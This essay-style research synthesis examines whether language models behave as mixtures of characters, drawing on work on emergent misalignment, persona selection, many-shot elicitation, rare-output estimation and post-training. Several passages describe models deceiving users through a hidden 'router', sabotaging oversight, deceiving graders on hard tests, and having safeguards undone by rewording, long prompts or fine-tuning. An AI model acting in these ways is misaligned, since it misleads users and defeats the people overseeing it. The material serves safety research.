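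These vectors look more like combinable traits than whole characters. Chen and colleagues broke "evil" down into narrower features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. Later work described in the textbook extracted ten vectors for the Big Five model of personality, one for each end of its five dimensions, and combined them algebraically to control several traits at once. As with the sarcastic doctor, a model can produce a combination of traits without having a separate component for that combination.

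*The Assistant Axis* (2026) also reports a single direction that measures how far a model is speaking as its default character, the Assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, the Assistant is at one extreme of this axis, close to helpful, professional human types, and steering the other way seems to make models lose track of being an AI assistant. The same axis exists in the corresponding base models, where it appears to represent Assistant-like human characters, so post-training seems to have moved the model to one end of an existing axis.

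The model's position on the axis isn't fixed. Deliberate prompts can move it away from the Assistant's end, and so can some ordinary conversations, such as emotional ones. (The paper also proposes activation capping, which limits this movement and is a safeguard rather than evidence about structure.)

A perfect mixture of two characters would also produce a single axis, because its predictions would depend on who is speaking only through one number, the log-odds of one character over the other. Continuations from halfway along the axis would distinguish a mixture from a model that combines traits. In a mixture, half of them would come from one character and half from the other, while a model that combines traits would write every continuation as something in between. There is some evidence for each. The two distinct types of answer that Llama 2 gave in Wolf and colleagues' experiment look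 like a mixture. But when Vetter and colleagues steered Gemma 3 with its strongest feature, it sometimes proposed a cruel plan and added a disclaimer that the plan was hypothetical, which looks more like a blend.

### Fine-tuning that damages the characters

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages a network's ability to represent different characters and keep them apart, as well as changing the characters' weights in the mixture. If fine-tuning changed only the weights, a prompt that asks for one of the other characters should still bring it out unchanged, but Costa and Vicente report that it doesn't.

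They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, each in three versions: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned on secure code. Each version played 100 characters and rated 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times per question. That makes 30,000 ratings per version. In GPT-4o, the share of ratings at the two extremes rose from 19% in the original to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code. Across the four model families, the average divergence of the ratings from the originals was 2.03 bits after insecure code and 0.57 after secure code. (A bit is about 0.7 nats.)

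The characters also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente measure consistency as one divided by the typical spread of a character's repeated answers to the same question. It fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code, so the spread roughly quadrupled. But it also fell by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so fine-tuning in general accounts for much of the damage. General knowledge didn't clearly suffer in any of the models, and GPT-4o still made no errors in 300 attempts to look up numbers in a table.

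Ratings alone can't rule out reweighting. If a malicious character had almost the same weight as the requested one, small differences could decide which of them answered, and the answers would jump around in a similar way. Costa and Vicente therefore also recorded the activations of one of the Qwen models for 1,000 character descriptions, and counted the directions along which they effectively vary:

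PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th direction. If the variance is spread equally over k directions and is zero in all others, PR equals k. PR was lower in the version trained on insecure code than in the other two, most clearly in the last layers. This result is harder to reconcile with reweighting, because all three versions processed the same descriptions.

This means that training can change the components P₋ and P₊ in the Behavior Expectation Bounds, as well as the weight α. So we can't assume that a component inferred from the base model's training text has changed only in weight. The experiment tested only narrow fine-tuning, not the much broader post-training that produces a chatbot.

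### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues give the most developed account of how these findings fit together. In their persona selection model, pre-training teaches the network a distribution over characters, including many possible versions of the Assistant. Each post-training example then acts as evidence, making the versions that would have given the answer in that example more probable and the others less so. A prompt narrows the distribution further. They don't claim that the Assistant is one consistent character, that the model always stays in character, or that post-training teaches nothing new.

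The mixture view explains emergent misalignment as an inference about who would write insecure code. If each of the 6,000 insecure answers provided 0.01 nats of evidence for a malicious writer, together they would provide 60 nats, enough to raise a character with a weight of 10⁻²⁶ to even odds. This explanation also fits a remedy called inoculation prompting. When the user's message in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the broad misalignment doesn't appear. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an AI called Pangolin answers in German, but on no examples of it doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German.

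Exact Bayesian updating fits less well with how quickly the effect reverses. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused. To cancel 60 nats of evidence, each harmless example would have to carry 30 times as much evidence as an insecure answer. That isn't impossible, but training may simply give recent examples more weight.

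Marks and colleagues also cite evidence that post-trained models reuse features from pre-training. Autoencoders trained on a base model usually work on the post-trained version too, and in one study fewer than 1% of the features were specific to the post-trained model. Marks and colleagues caution that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would notice them more often and overestimate the support for the theory.

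Some model behavior doesn't seem to come from any character. A chatbot may claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or say that 3 + 5 = 8 is wrong and correct itself in the next line. Strings of near-gibberish can make a model comply with harmful requests, though it's hard to see why they would suggest a compliant Assistant. Marks and colleagues attribute these behaviors to the network's failed attempts to portray the Assistant, just as an author who believes that water boils at 50°C will write characters who believe it too. That explanation is reasonable for arithmetic. But if we can always blame the portrayal, it's difficult to say what would count as evidence against the theory.

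One reader of the essay raised a similar objection about emergent misalignment. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the theory could also have explained the result if the fine-tuned models had stayed friendly. Whether the objection is fair depends on how deliberate the flaws in the training examples look, which is disputed. Predictions made before an experiment would be much stronger evidence than explanations after it.

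### Whether anything acts besides the characters

Even if the Assistant is a character, something else in the model might also pursue goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this but leave the question open. At one end, the model is a "shoggoth", named after a fictional monster, which has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs the characters and has no goals of its own.

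One of their experiments shows why the question is hard to settle. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete an unfinished user message that offered two tasks, one the Assistant likes and one it strongly dislikes, and said that a coin flip would decide between them. In the example they print, the model gave a probability of 88% to the side of the coin that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other side. The base model typically gave the two sides nearly equal probabilities. So the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant isn't writing. A shoggoth that shares those preferences would explain this, but so would traits leaking from one character into the rest of the model's output.

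The "router" is a possibility between the two extremes, in which post-training adds a simple mechanism that decides which character speaks. Suppose a model can write as Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to have Alice lie, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users even though neither character says anything dishonest.

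A router would also break the link between evidence and weight that the theorem depends on. If Alice and Bob are equally likely to be asked about the Olympics, the question isn't evidence for Bob, but the router selects him anyway. A router could bring in a refusing character whenever a prompt begins to favor an ill-behaved one, in which case lengthening the prompt might never draw out the ill-behaved character. It could also have a flaw that lets an ill-behaved character through after one ordinary sentence.

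### Heavier reinforcement learning

The evidence for characters comes mostly from models whose abilities derive largely from predicting human text. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior without human text, as it has in programs that learned chess and Go through self-play. Models that undergo more reinforcement learning may therefore depend less on characters from pre-training. *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario from 2025, describes one way this could happen, in which training on long tasks gradually distorts a model's helpful and honest identity until it makes convenient exceptions to honesty and pursues resources as a goal in itself.

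Marks and colleagues agree that much more post-training gives a model more opportunity to develop agency outside any character. They expect characters to survive because reusing an existing ability is easier for a network than building a new one, and because post-training mostly rewards conduct that a helpful person could plausibly show. Evidence on how much ability post-training adds is mixed. One 2025 study found that models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training text, while another found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues also say that their account did not become a worse guide to behavior during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they present this only as an impression.

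Experiments at OpenAI hint in the other direction. Rewarding o3-mini for bad advice made it broadly misaligned, and a named villain sometimes appeared in its reasoning. But when Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight without broad misalignment. These models had acquired particular bad habits, not a generally villainous character. The 2026 experiments by Vetter and colleagues and by Costa and Vicente don't help settle the question, because they fine-tuned models on written answers instead of rewarding them for completing tasks.

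A model might deceive in some situations without containing a separate deceptive character. For example, a model that deceives its graders only when a test is too hard to pass could behave well after any amount of villainous text, then deceive on an ordinary programming task whose tests it can't pass. The length of a prompt would then be of very little use in working out how to bring out the deception.

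## Zero probability and negligible probability

By Theorem 1, shrinking an ill-behaved component's prior weight from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ only lengthens the prompt that brings the component out. If the weight is exactly zero, the theorem guarantees nothing. How much this matters for a real chatbot depends on which probability we mean, and people often confuse three:

- the default probability, which is the chance of a behavior when nobody has designed the prompt to elicit it
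- the prior weight α of a component that shows the behavior
- the highest probability that any prompt can give the behavior

These can be far apart, as the earlier constant-rate counterexample and two invented mixtures show.

| Model | Default probability | Prior weight α | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate: one bad sentence in a million, whatever the prompt | 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |
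| Clean mixture: an always-bad component with weight 10⁻⁹, and a component that is never bad | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| Mixture with slips: the same, but the good component writes one bad sentence in a million | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | close to 1 |

In a test with ordinary queries, the constant-rate model looks a thousand times worse than the clean mixture, although no prompt can make it any worse. Stopping the slips in the last model would cut its default probability a thousandfold without changing α. A low default probability does limit α, which can't be more than twice the default probability if the ill-behaved component behaves badly at least half the time, but it doesn't limit the highest probability that a prompt can produce.

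In real models, a slight change of wording can raise a tiny probability enormously. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five chat models with public weights on 313 harmful questions. It estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had a 5 × 10⁻¹² chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. Another language model then reworded the question 25 times, without using any attack techniques, and the most effective version had an estimated chance of 1.5 × 10⁻³. Someone who kept repeating the question would need about 200 billion attempts on average to get a harmful answer with the original wording, and about 700 with the new one.

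The lower estimate is rough, since nobody could check it by drawing that many answers. The mixture picture also doesn't explain the jump very well, because the new wording would have to provide about 20 nats of evidence that the speaker is ill-behaved, yet it is no more sinister than the old wording. It seems more likely that Phi-4's refusal depended on particular words.

### Softmax and samplers that cut off unlikely tokens

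The softmax function, which makes each token's probability proportional to the exponential of its score, never outputs exactly zero, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. A token that scores 50 points below the leader still has a probability of up to 2 × 10⁻²². (Computers do round: with 32-bit numbers, the result becomes zero once the gap exceeds about 104 points.)

Every text therefore has a positive probability, but this gives only a very small lower bound on α. Suppose every token has a probability of at least c after any text. Then every text of N tokens has a probability of at least c^N, and any distribution over such texts is a component with a weight of at least c^N. With c at 10⁻¹⁰ and a window of 1,000 tokens, this guarantees a weight of only 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. For a weight that small, Theorem 1 requires about 4,600 sentences at a β of 5, which wouldn't fit in the window.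 Any weight large enough to matter has to come from what the model learned rather than from the softmax.

Programs that generate text often give some tokens a probability of exactly zero, because they discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. It then rescales their probabilities and gives every other token a probability of zero, as *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) sets out formally. In an example from *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), OpenAI's GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name". With a threshold of 0.95, nucleus sampling keeps only "is", so it can't produce "was", which is also a good continuation.

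The sampler makes this cut again at every step, based on the text so far, as *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) describes. Suppose a harmful answer must start with a token whose probability is 0.001 after an ordinary question and 0.96 after a long prompt from the ill-behaved component. With a threshold of 0.95, the sampler lowers that probability to exactly zero after the ordinary question and raises it to one after the long prompt.

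Users can also type sentences that the sampler would never generate, and the model still conditions on them using its full probabilities. Wolf and colleagues note that the prompts from Theorem 1 also work with nucleus sampling and with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, because the prompts shift the model's whole distribution toward that of the ill-behaved component.

A sampler can also assign zero probability to text that people write. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson et al. (2023) proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero true probability. But they point out that any such threshold also discards some tokens that people use.

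### Prompt lengths for very small weights

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so a probability that starts at zero stays there, while one that starts above zero can grow large if the evidence has no upper limit. The table shows the lengths from Theorem 1, in sentences and before rounding up, with a margin ε of 0.1. Wolf and colleagues suggest values of 5 to 20 for β. The last column covers two components that are much harder to tell apart.

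| Prior weight α | β = 5 | β = 20 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 | 0.9 | 350 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.9 | 1.2 | 488 |
| 10⁻¹² | 6.3 | 1.6 | 626 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 47 | 12 | 4,679 |

Each tenfold cut in α adds 2.3/β sentences, which is about half a sentence at a β of 5.

A tiny probability is effectively zero mainly when something limits the length of a prompt or the number of attempts. The prompts in the last column would all fit in a window of a million tokens, but none would fit in a window of 4,000, where α might as well be zero for the attacker. A small probability also protects about as well as zero if an attacker needs billions of attempts and has to pay for each one. Long prompts and repeated attempts also give a provider more chances to notice the attack.

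None of this helps much once someone has found a short prompt that works, because others can copy it. If people can download the weights, they can also search for one on their own computers, where the provider can't see them.

### Removing knowledge from the training text

One way to aim for a true zero is to keep unwanted material out of the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A more selective filter for the final phase ran the flagged documents through a small classifier and kept nearly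 half of them.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on biology questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-option test, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version of the test in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

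O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of biology papers of the kind the filter was meant to remove. The filtered models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps. They report that a few hundred steps or fewer are consistently enough to undo earlier kinds of safeguards, which developers add after the main training.

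Those safeguards include unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a related method that scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful text. It did about as well as filtering when the model was asked direct questions, but it quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Those articles probably taught the model little about bioweapons, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights, and circuit breaking had only made it hard to reach.

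Even successful filtering doesn't reduce the highest probability to zero, because a prompt can supply what the training text lacked. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 more questions with a language model's help, and the filtered models did well when given a paper abstract containing the answer to each one. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no defense they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts. They point out that an attacker who can find the right document gains little from having a model read it.

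Filtering facts is also different from filtering characters. A model that has never read about a pathogen can't recite its properties from memory, but it may still have a character who would gladly help spread it. Filtering could make that character less competent without changing his weight. To remove him, developers would have to filter out descriptions of malicious conduct, which appear in novels, court reports and history books. Even then, a model that can combine traits might recreate him from harmless ones.

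### Estimating probabilities too small to observe

A behavior with a one-in-a-billion chance per query will almost certainly not appear in a test with a million queries. If a billion queries arrive after release and each carries that risk independently, the chance of at least one occurrence is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%

The expected number of occurrences is one, but there is a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more. In a similar example, Angell and colleagues put the probability of at least one occurrence at about 1, using an approximation that works only when the expected number is far below one. To keep the risk of any occurrence below 1%, a developer would have to get the probability per query below about 10⁻¹¹.

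Repeated sampling can reveal harmful answers that a single answer misses. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the 313 harmful questions. When Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They steered a model's activations to create an unsafe version, sampled answers from it, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If an answer has a probability of 10⁻⁵ under the original and 0.1 under the unsafe version, each sample counts as 0.0001 of a harmful answer. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It can fail badly when the unsafe version produces the wrong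 kind of harm. For one question to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was exactly zero, yet a rewording of the same question had an estimated 14% chance of a harmful answer.

In those experiments the question is fixed and the answer is random. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the opposite case, in which the input is random and the model always outputs its most probable token. They used transformers of one, two and four layers and chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured these probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs for each model and kind of input, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

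Importance sampling, which here means searching for inputs that produce the token, worked best. An alternative splits each internal activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, so 65,536 samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method was less accurate but doesn't require finding an input that triggers the behavior. Wu and Hilton explain that this could matter for a model that scrambles its input like a cryptographic hash, because nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, but that output's probability would still be easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

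A failed search gives an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this often happens with importance sampling on the rarest tokens. The usual error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they proposed one that stays finite and lets the user decide how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. The ranking of methods depended on that choice. The recombination method tends to overestimate, so it can rank first when underestimating is treated as the worse mistake.

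In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small test to try to predict how likely the worst query in a large deployment is to produce a harmful output. They measured this probability for each test query. Let Q(n) be the probability level that only one query in n exceeds. They assumed that −ln Q(n) follows a power law, fitted it to the ten highest probabilities in the test, and extrapolated to larger n. If −ln Q(n) were 16 at 100 queries and 12 at 1,000, it would shrink by a quarter with each tenfold increase, to 9 at 10,000 and 6.75 at 100,000. The worst query's probability would rise from about one in 9 million at 100 queries to about one in 850 at 100,000.

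When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the highest risk from any query among 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one specific harmful text, so they understate the chance of harmful output in general. The method also assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, which would not be true if attackers adapted their prompts to the model.

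OpenAI makes its test queries realistic by replaying past conversations with a new model before release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the company tested this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. Even if OpenAI had replayed them all with one model and never seen a particular behavior, that behavior's true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3 in a million (the upper end of a 95% interval), or about 2,300 occurrences in a billion queries.

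Every such estimate depends on where the prompts come from. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generated artificial prompts from random numbers and estimated how often models responded with extremely long or repetitive text. To estimate the probability of rare events, they broke each one into a chain of more likely steps, so that a one-in-a-thousand event might become three steps, each with a probability of one in ten. As few as 200 queries were enough, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the results varied substantially with the source of the prompts. Eshra and colleagues warn against treating them as rates in actual use.

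None of these methods estimates the highest probability that any prompt could produce. For models that might behave well only during tests, Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution broad enough to give every possible input some probability. But if tokens were drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 and only one 100-token prompt produced the behavior, its probability would be about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, which the estimate would have to distinguish from zero.

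## What post-training does to unwanted characters

Post-training might remove an ill-behaved character by reducing its prior weight to exactly zero, lower the weight but keep it positive, or change the character's behavior so that it refuses requests it used to accept. These outcomes look the same in a test with ordinary questions, because the harmful answers stop in all three cases. They differ when the prompt is long, because Theorem 1 applies to a character that has only become rarer, but not to one that has been removed or has become well-behaved.

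### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores the texts that a language model writes, and training raises the average score. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the quantity to maximize as

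J(π) = (average of r(x) over texts x from π) − λ · D(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the model before this training, π is the model after it, r(x) is the reward for text x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best model would write only the highest-scoring text. With it, the best model is

π*(x) = π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, write out the divergence and combine it with the reward:

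J(π) = −λ · (average of ln[ π(x) / (π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/λ)) ]) = λ · ln Z − λ · D(π‖π*)

The term λ · ln Z doesn't depend on π. The divergence D(π‖π*) is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so J is highest at π*.

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and e^(r(x)/λ) as the likelihood. For example, if λ is 1 and r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that a reader accepts x, then π* is the distribution of the original model's texts given that the reader accepts them.

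Multiplying by e^(r(x)/λ) can't turn a positive probability into zero unless the reward is minus infinity. For an absolute rule, such as never cursing, Korbak and colleagues suggest a different target, which gives zero probability to every text that breaks the rule and keeps the others in their original proportions. A network that ends in a softmax can only approximate that target.

Korbak and colleagues don't discuss mixtures, but we can substitute one for π₀. Let Z₋ be the average of e^(r(x)/λ) over texts from the ill-behaved component P₋, and Z₊ the same average for P₊. The best model is again a mixture, with

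- new prior odds: α′/(1 − α′) = α/(1 − α) × Z₋/Z₊
- a new ill-behaved component: P₋′(x) = P₋(x) · e^(r(x)/λ) / Z₋

and a well-behaved component altered in the same way. Both weights stay positive.

Suppose P₋ starts with a weight of 1% and writes a bad text 90% of the time, P₊ writes one 1% of the time, and good texts score 10λ higher than bad ones. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, training reduces the weight of P₋ only tenfold, to about 0.1%. Most of the improvement comes from a change in how the character behaves, since the altered component writes a bad text only 0.04% of the time, down from 90%.

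If P₋ never writes a good text, training has no better behavior to reinforce in it and can only lower its weight, which drops to about one in 2 million. An attacker can make up for this drop with 10 more nats of evidence, which takes two sentences at a β of 5.

### The same penalty after a long prompt

In chat training, the reward is for an answer y to a prompt x, and the penalty compares the two models' answers to the same prompt. The best model is then

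π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ)

for every prompt x separately. This weakens the attack in Theorem 1. Suppose a long prompt has given the ill-behaved component so much weight that the original model would refuse a harmful request only 1% of the time. If refusing scores 10λ higher than complying, the probability of the harmful answer after ideal training is

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 · e¹⁰) ≈ 0.45%

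The table shows how this depends on the original model's chance of refusing after the same prompt.

| Chance of refusing before training | Chance of a harmful answer after ideal training |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 0.45% |
| 0.01% | 31% |
| 0.0001% | 98% |

An attacker therefore needs a prompt after which the original model would refuse less than about once in 22,000 tries. If P₋ never refuses, such prompts exist, because each added sentence makes a refusal less likely. But if P₋ refuses at least 1% of the time after every prompt, no prompt can raise the harmful answer's probability above 0.45%. The factor Z₋/Z₊ can also vary between prompts, so the trained model may no longer have a fixed α.

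Real training covers only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and the network has to generalize to the rest. If it learns to refuse after short questions but not after a hundred harmful examples, its answers after those examples may stay close to the original model's, and the probability of the harmful answer could be near 99% instead of 0.45%. The bounds are therefore most relevant for long or unusual prompts to which training hasn't generalized.

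Practice differs from the ideal in other ways. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping the training early, and treats the result of Korbak and colleagues as only suggestive of what happens in practice. The reward may also be wrong. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which the people who compared answers for the reward model agreed only about 70% of the time.

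### What further training can bring back

As with circuit breaking, post-training has not removed a behavior if a little unrelated training can restore it. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying abilities of small models trained on artificial tasks. It usually added a minimal transformation, or "wrapper", on top of those abilities, and a few steps of further training on a related task were enough to revive the hidden ability.

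Safety training in chat models can be similarly fragile. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), fine-tuning a model on harmless math problems can break its safeguards. The paper proposes that safety depends on a few sensitive directions in the weights. Training on an unrelated task barely changes the weights along these directions at first, but later steps drift into them.

More safety training helps models resist attacks after later fine-tuning. *LoX* (2025) trained models on between 22,500 and 65,600 examples of safe behavior and then fine-tuned them on other data. Attacks then succeeded 33% of the time against the model trained on the fewest safety examples and 15% of the time against the model trained on the most.

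These results make full removal unlikely, but they don't show that a prompt can bring the behavior back. Fine-tuning changes the weights and prompting doesn't, so a behavior that fine-tuning revives might still be one that no prompt can produce.

### A curve that separates weight from conduct

To find out what post-training changes, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fit a formula to a model's behavior as the number of examples in its prompt grows. For one demonstrated behavior and one alternative, the probability of the next example after n examples is

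(ρ · p^(Kn+1) + (1 − ρ) · q^(Kn+1)) / (ρ · p^(Kn) + (1 − ρ) · q^(Kn))

- ρ is the prior weight of the demonstrated behavior, which is α if that behavior is the ill-behaved one.
- p is the probability of an example under the demonstrated behavior.
- q is the probability of the same example under the alternative.
- K is an efficiency coefficient, which allows an example to count for more or less than one full Bayesian update.

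Each example adds K · ln(p/q) nats, which corresponds to β but per example instead of per sentence.

With ρ = 0.001, p = 0.8, q = 0.08 and K = 1, the probability starts at 8%, reaches 44% after three examples and levels off at 80%. Cutting ρ to one in a million delays the rise by three examples but doesn't lower the final level. Cutting K to 0.1 means it takes thirty examples to reach 44% instead of three. Cutting p to 0.4 halves the final level. In principle, researchers can therefore use the fitted values to distinguish a rarer character from one that behaves differently.

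The formula assumes that all examples are identical and add the same amount of evidence. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), evidence accumulates more slowly as the number of examples grows. Arora and colleagues compared their law with a logistic curve and two power laws from earlier work on many-shot demonstrations. The table gives the average errors, calculated as the typical difference between the predicted and observed probabilities, divided by the average observed probability.

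| Law | Synthetic, before post-training | Same, predicted from the first 5% of examples | Synthetic, after fine-tuning | Synthetic, after preference training | Seven chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.0704 | 0.0852 | 0.1628 |
| Power | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.0695 | 0.0847 | 0.1675 |
| Bounded power | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.0687 | 0.0839 | 0.1637 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.0684 | 0.0834 | 0.1599 |

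The Bayesian law was clearly best at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%. With the first 10%, the ordinary power law was slightly more accurate on average. After post-training, the Bayesian law fitted slightly worse than the other three. Arora and colleagues accept that they haven't proved that language models are Bayesian, because the other laws also fit well. The main advantage of their law is that its parameters have a meaning.

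### Post-training on synthetic data

The synthetic models were small transformers trained on GINC, Xie and colleagues' dataset, which mixes text from five hidden Markov models in equal shares. Before post-training, the fitted priors were roughly equal, as expected from the equal shares, and K rose with the length of the examples.

Arora and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on text from only one of the five processes. A small amount of training shifted the prior strongly toward that process but changed the models' knowledge of the other four little. The shift was abrupt, and larger models needed more training before it happened. Heavier training also lowered p for the other four processes, which changed their behavior as well as their weight in the prior.

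They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred text more probable relative to the other. With DPO, p fell for all five processes, including the favored one. DPO rewards only relative probability, so a model can improve by this measure while both texts become less probable. All four laws fitted worse as training continued.

In the DPO experiment, the prompt for every training pair was only a start-of-document marker. The fine-tuning data contained nothing from the unwanted processes. So neither method trained a model to resist prompts full of unwanted examples, like those in the later test. The experiments show what happens when training doesn't cover long prompts, but not whether covering them would work.

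### Llama 3.1 before and after post-training

Arora and colleagues also tested seven chat models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They filled the context windows with examples from two reasoning tests, three personality tests (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) and a new set of harmful requests. For the harmful requests, they used answers written by an uncensored model, each starting with "Here is how", and measured the probability of that opening.

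The laws did much worse on harmful requests than the averages in the table suggest. For Gemma 2B, every law's typical error was larger than the average probability it was meant to predict. For Llama 3.1 8B, the Bayesian law's typical error was about 19% of the average probability.

Arora and colleagues used the Bayesian law to compare the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with Instruct, its post-trained version. Instruct had a lower prior for harmful answers and for the three personality traits, but enough examples still raised the posterior close to its maximum. They conclude that post-training reduced the prior probability of harmful behavior but not the model's ability to pick it up from examples.

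If only the prior had changed, K and p would be about the same in both versions. The fitted values are quite different:

| Test | K, Base | K, Instruct | p, Base | p, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.62 and 0.61 | 1.00 and 0.99 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.62 and 0.53 | 1.00 and 0.98 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61 and 0.63 | 1.00 and 0.99 |

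(The personality tests have two values of p because Arora and colleagues fitted a character with the trait and one without it.)

For harmful requests, p is the level that the curve approaches as examples accumulate, and it is less than half as high in Instruct as in the base model. Post-training therefore seems to have changed how the harmful character behaves too, although p measures only the likelihood of the phrase "Here is how", not the harm in what follows. On the personality tests, p was higher in Instruct. The base model gave the expected answer only slightly more than half the time, even once the examples had made clear which character was speaking, while Instruct gave it almost every time, whether or not the character was psychopathic. So the comparison supports the claim that many examples can still bring out suppressed behavior, but not the stronger claim that post-training changed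 only the prior.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that as an instruction-tuned model's prompt filled up with first-person statements from one character, the model's internal state moved toward the direction for that character. The match between the two reached an average of 0.96 across three characters, on a scale where 1 is a complete match.

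### Whether post-training makes characters easier to tell apart

Wolf and colleagues conjecture that post-training lowers α but raises β. They repeated their experiment on Llama 2 13B, the base model behind the chat model they had tested, and estimated β from how quickly the model's divergence from the stand-in fell with each sentence. The base model's β was between 1 and 2, and the chat model's was about five times higher on both agreeableness and anti-immigration.

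If the conjecture is right, a character could become much rarer in ordinary use and yet easier to elicit. Bringing a character to even odds takes roughly ln(1/α)/β sentences, which is about seven when α is one in a thousand and β is 1, but about four when α is one in a billion and β is 5. To cancel out a fivefold rise in β, post-training would have to reduce α from one in a thousand to one in 10¹⁵.

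In the experiment, post-training made the model harder to push into giving bad answers. After a single sentence, the base model gave bad answers, while the chat model's answers were all still good.

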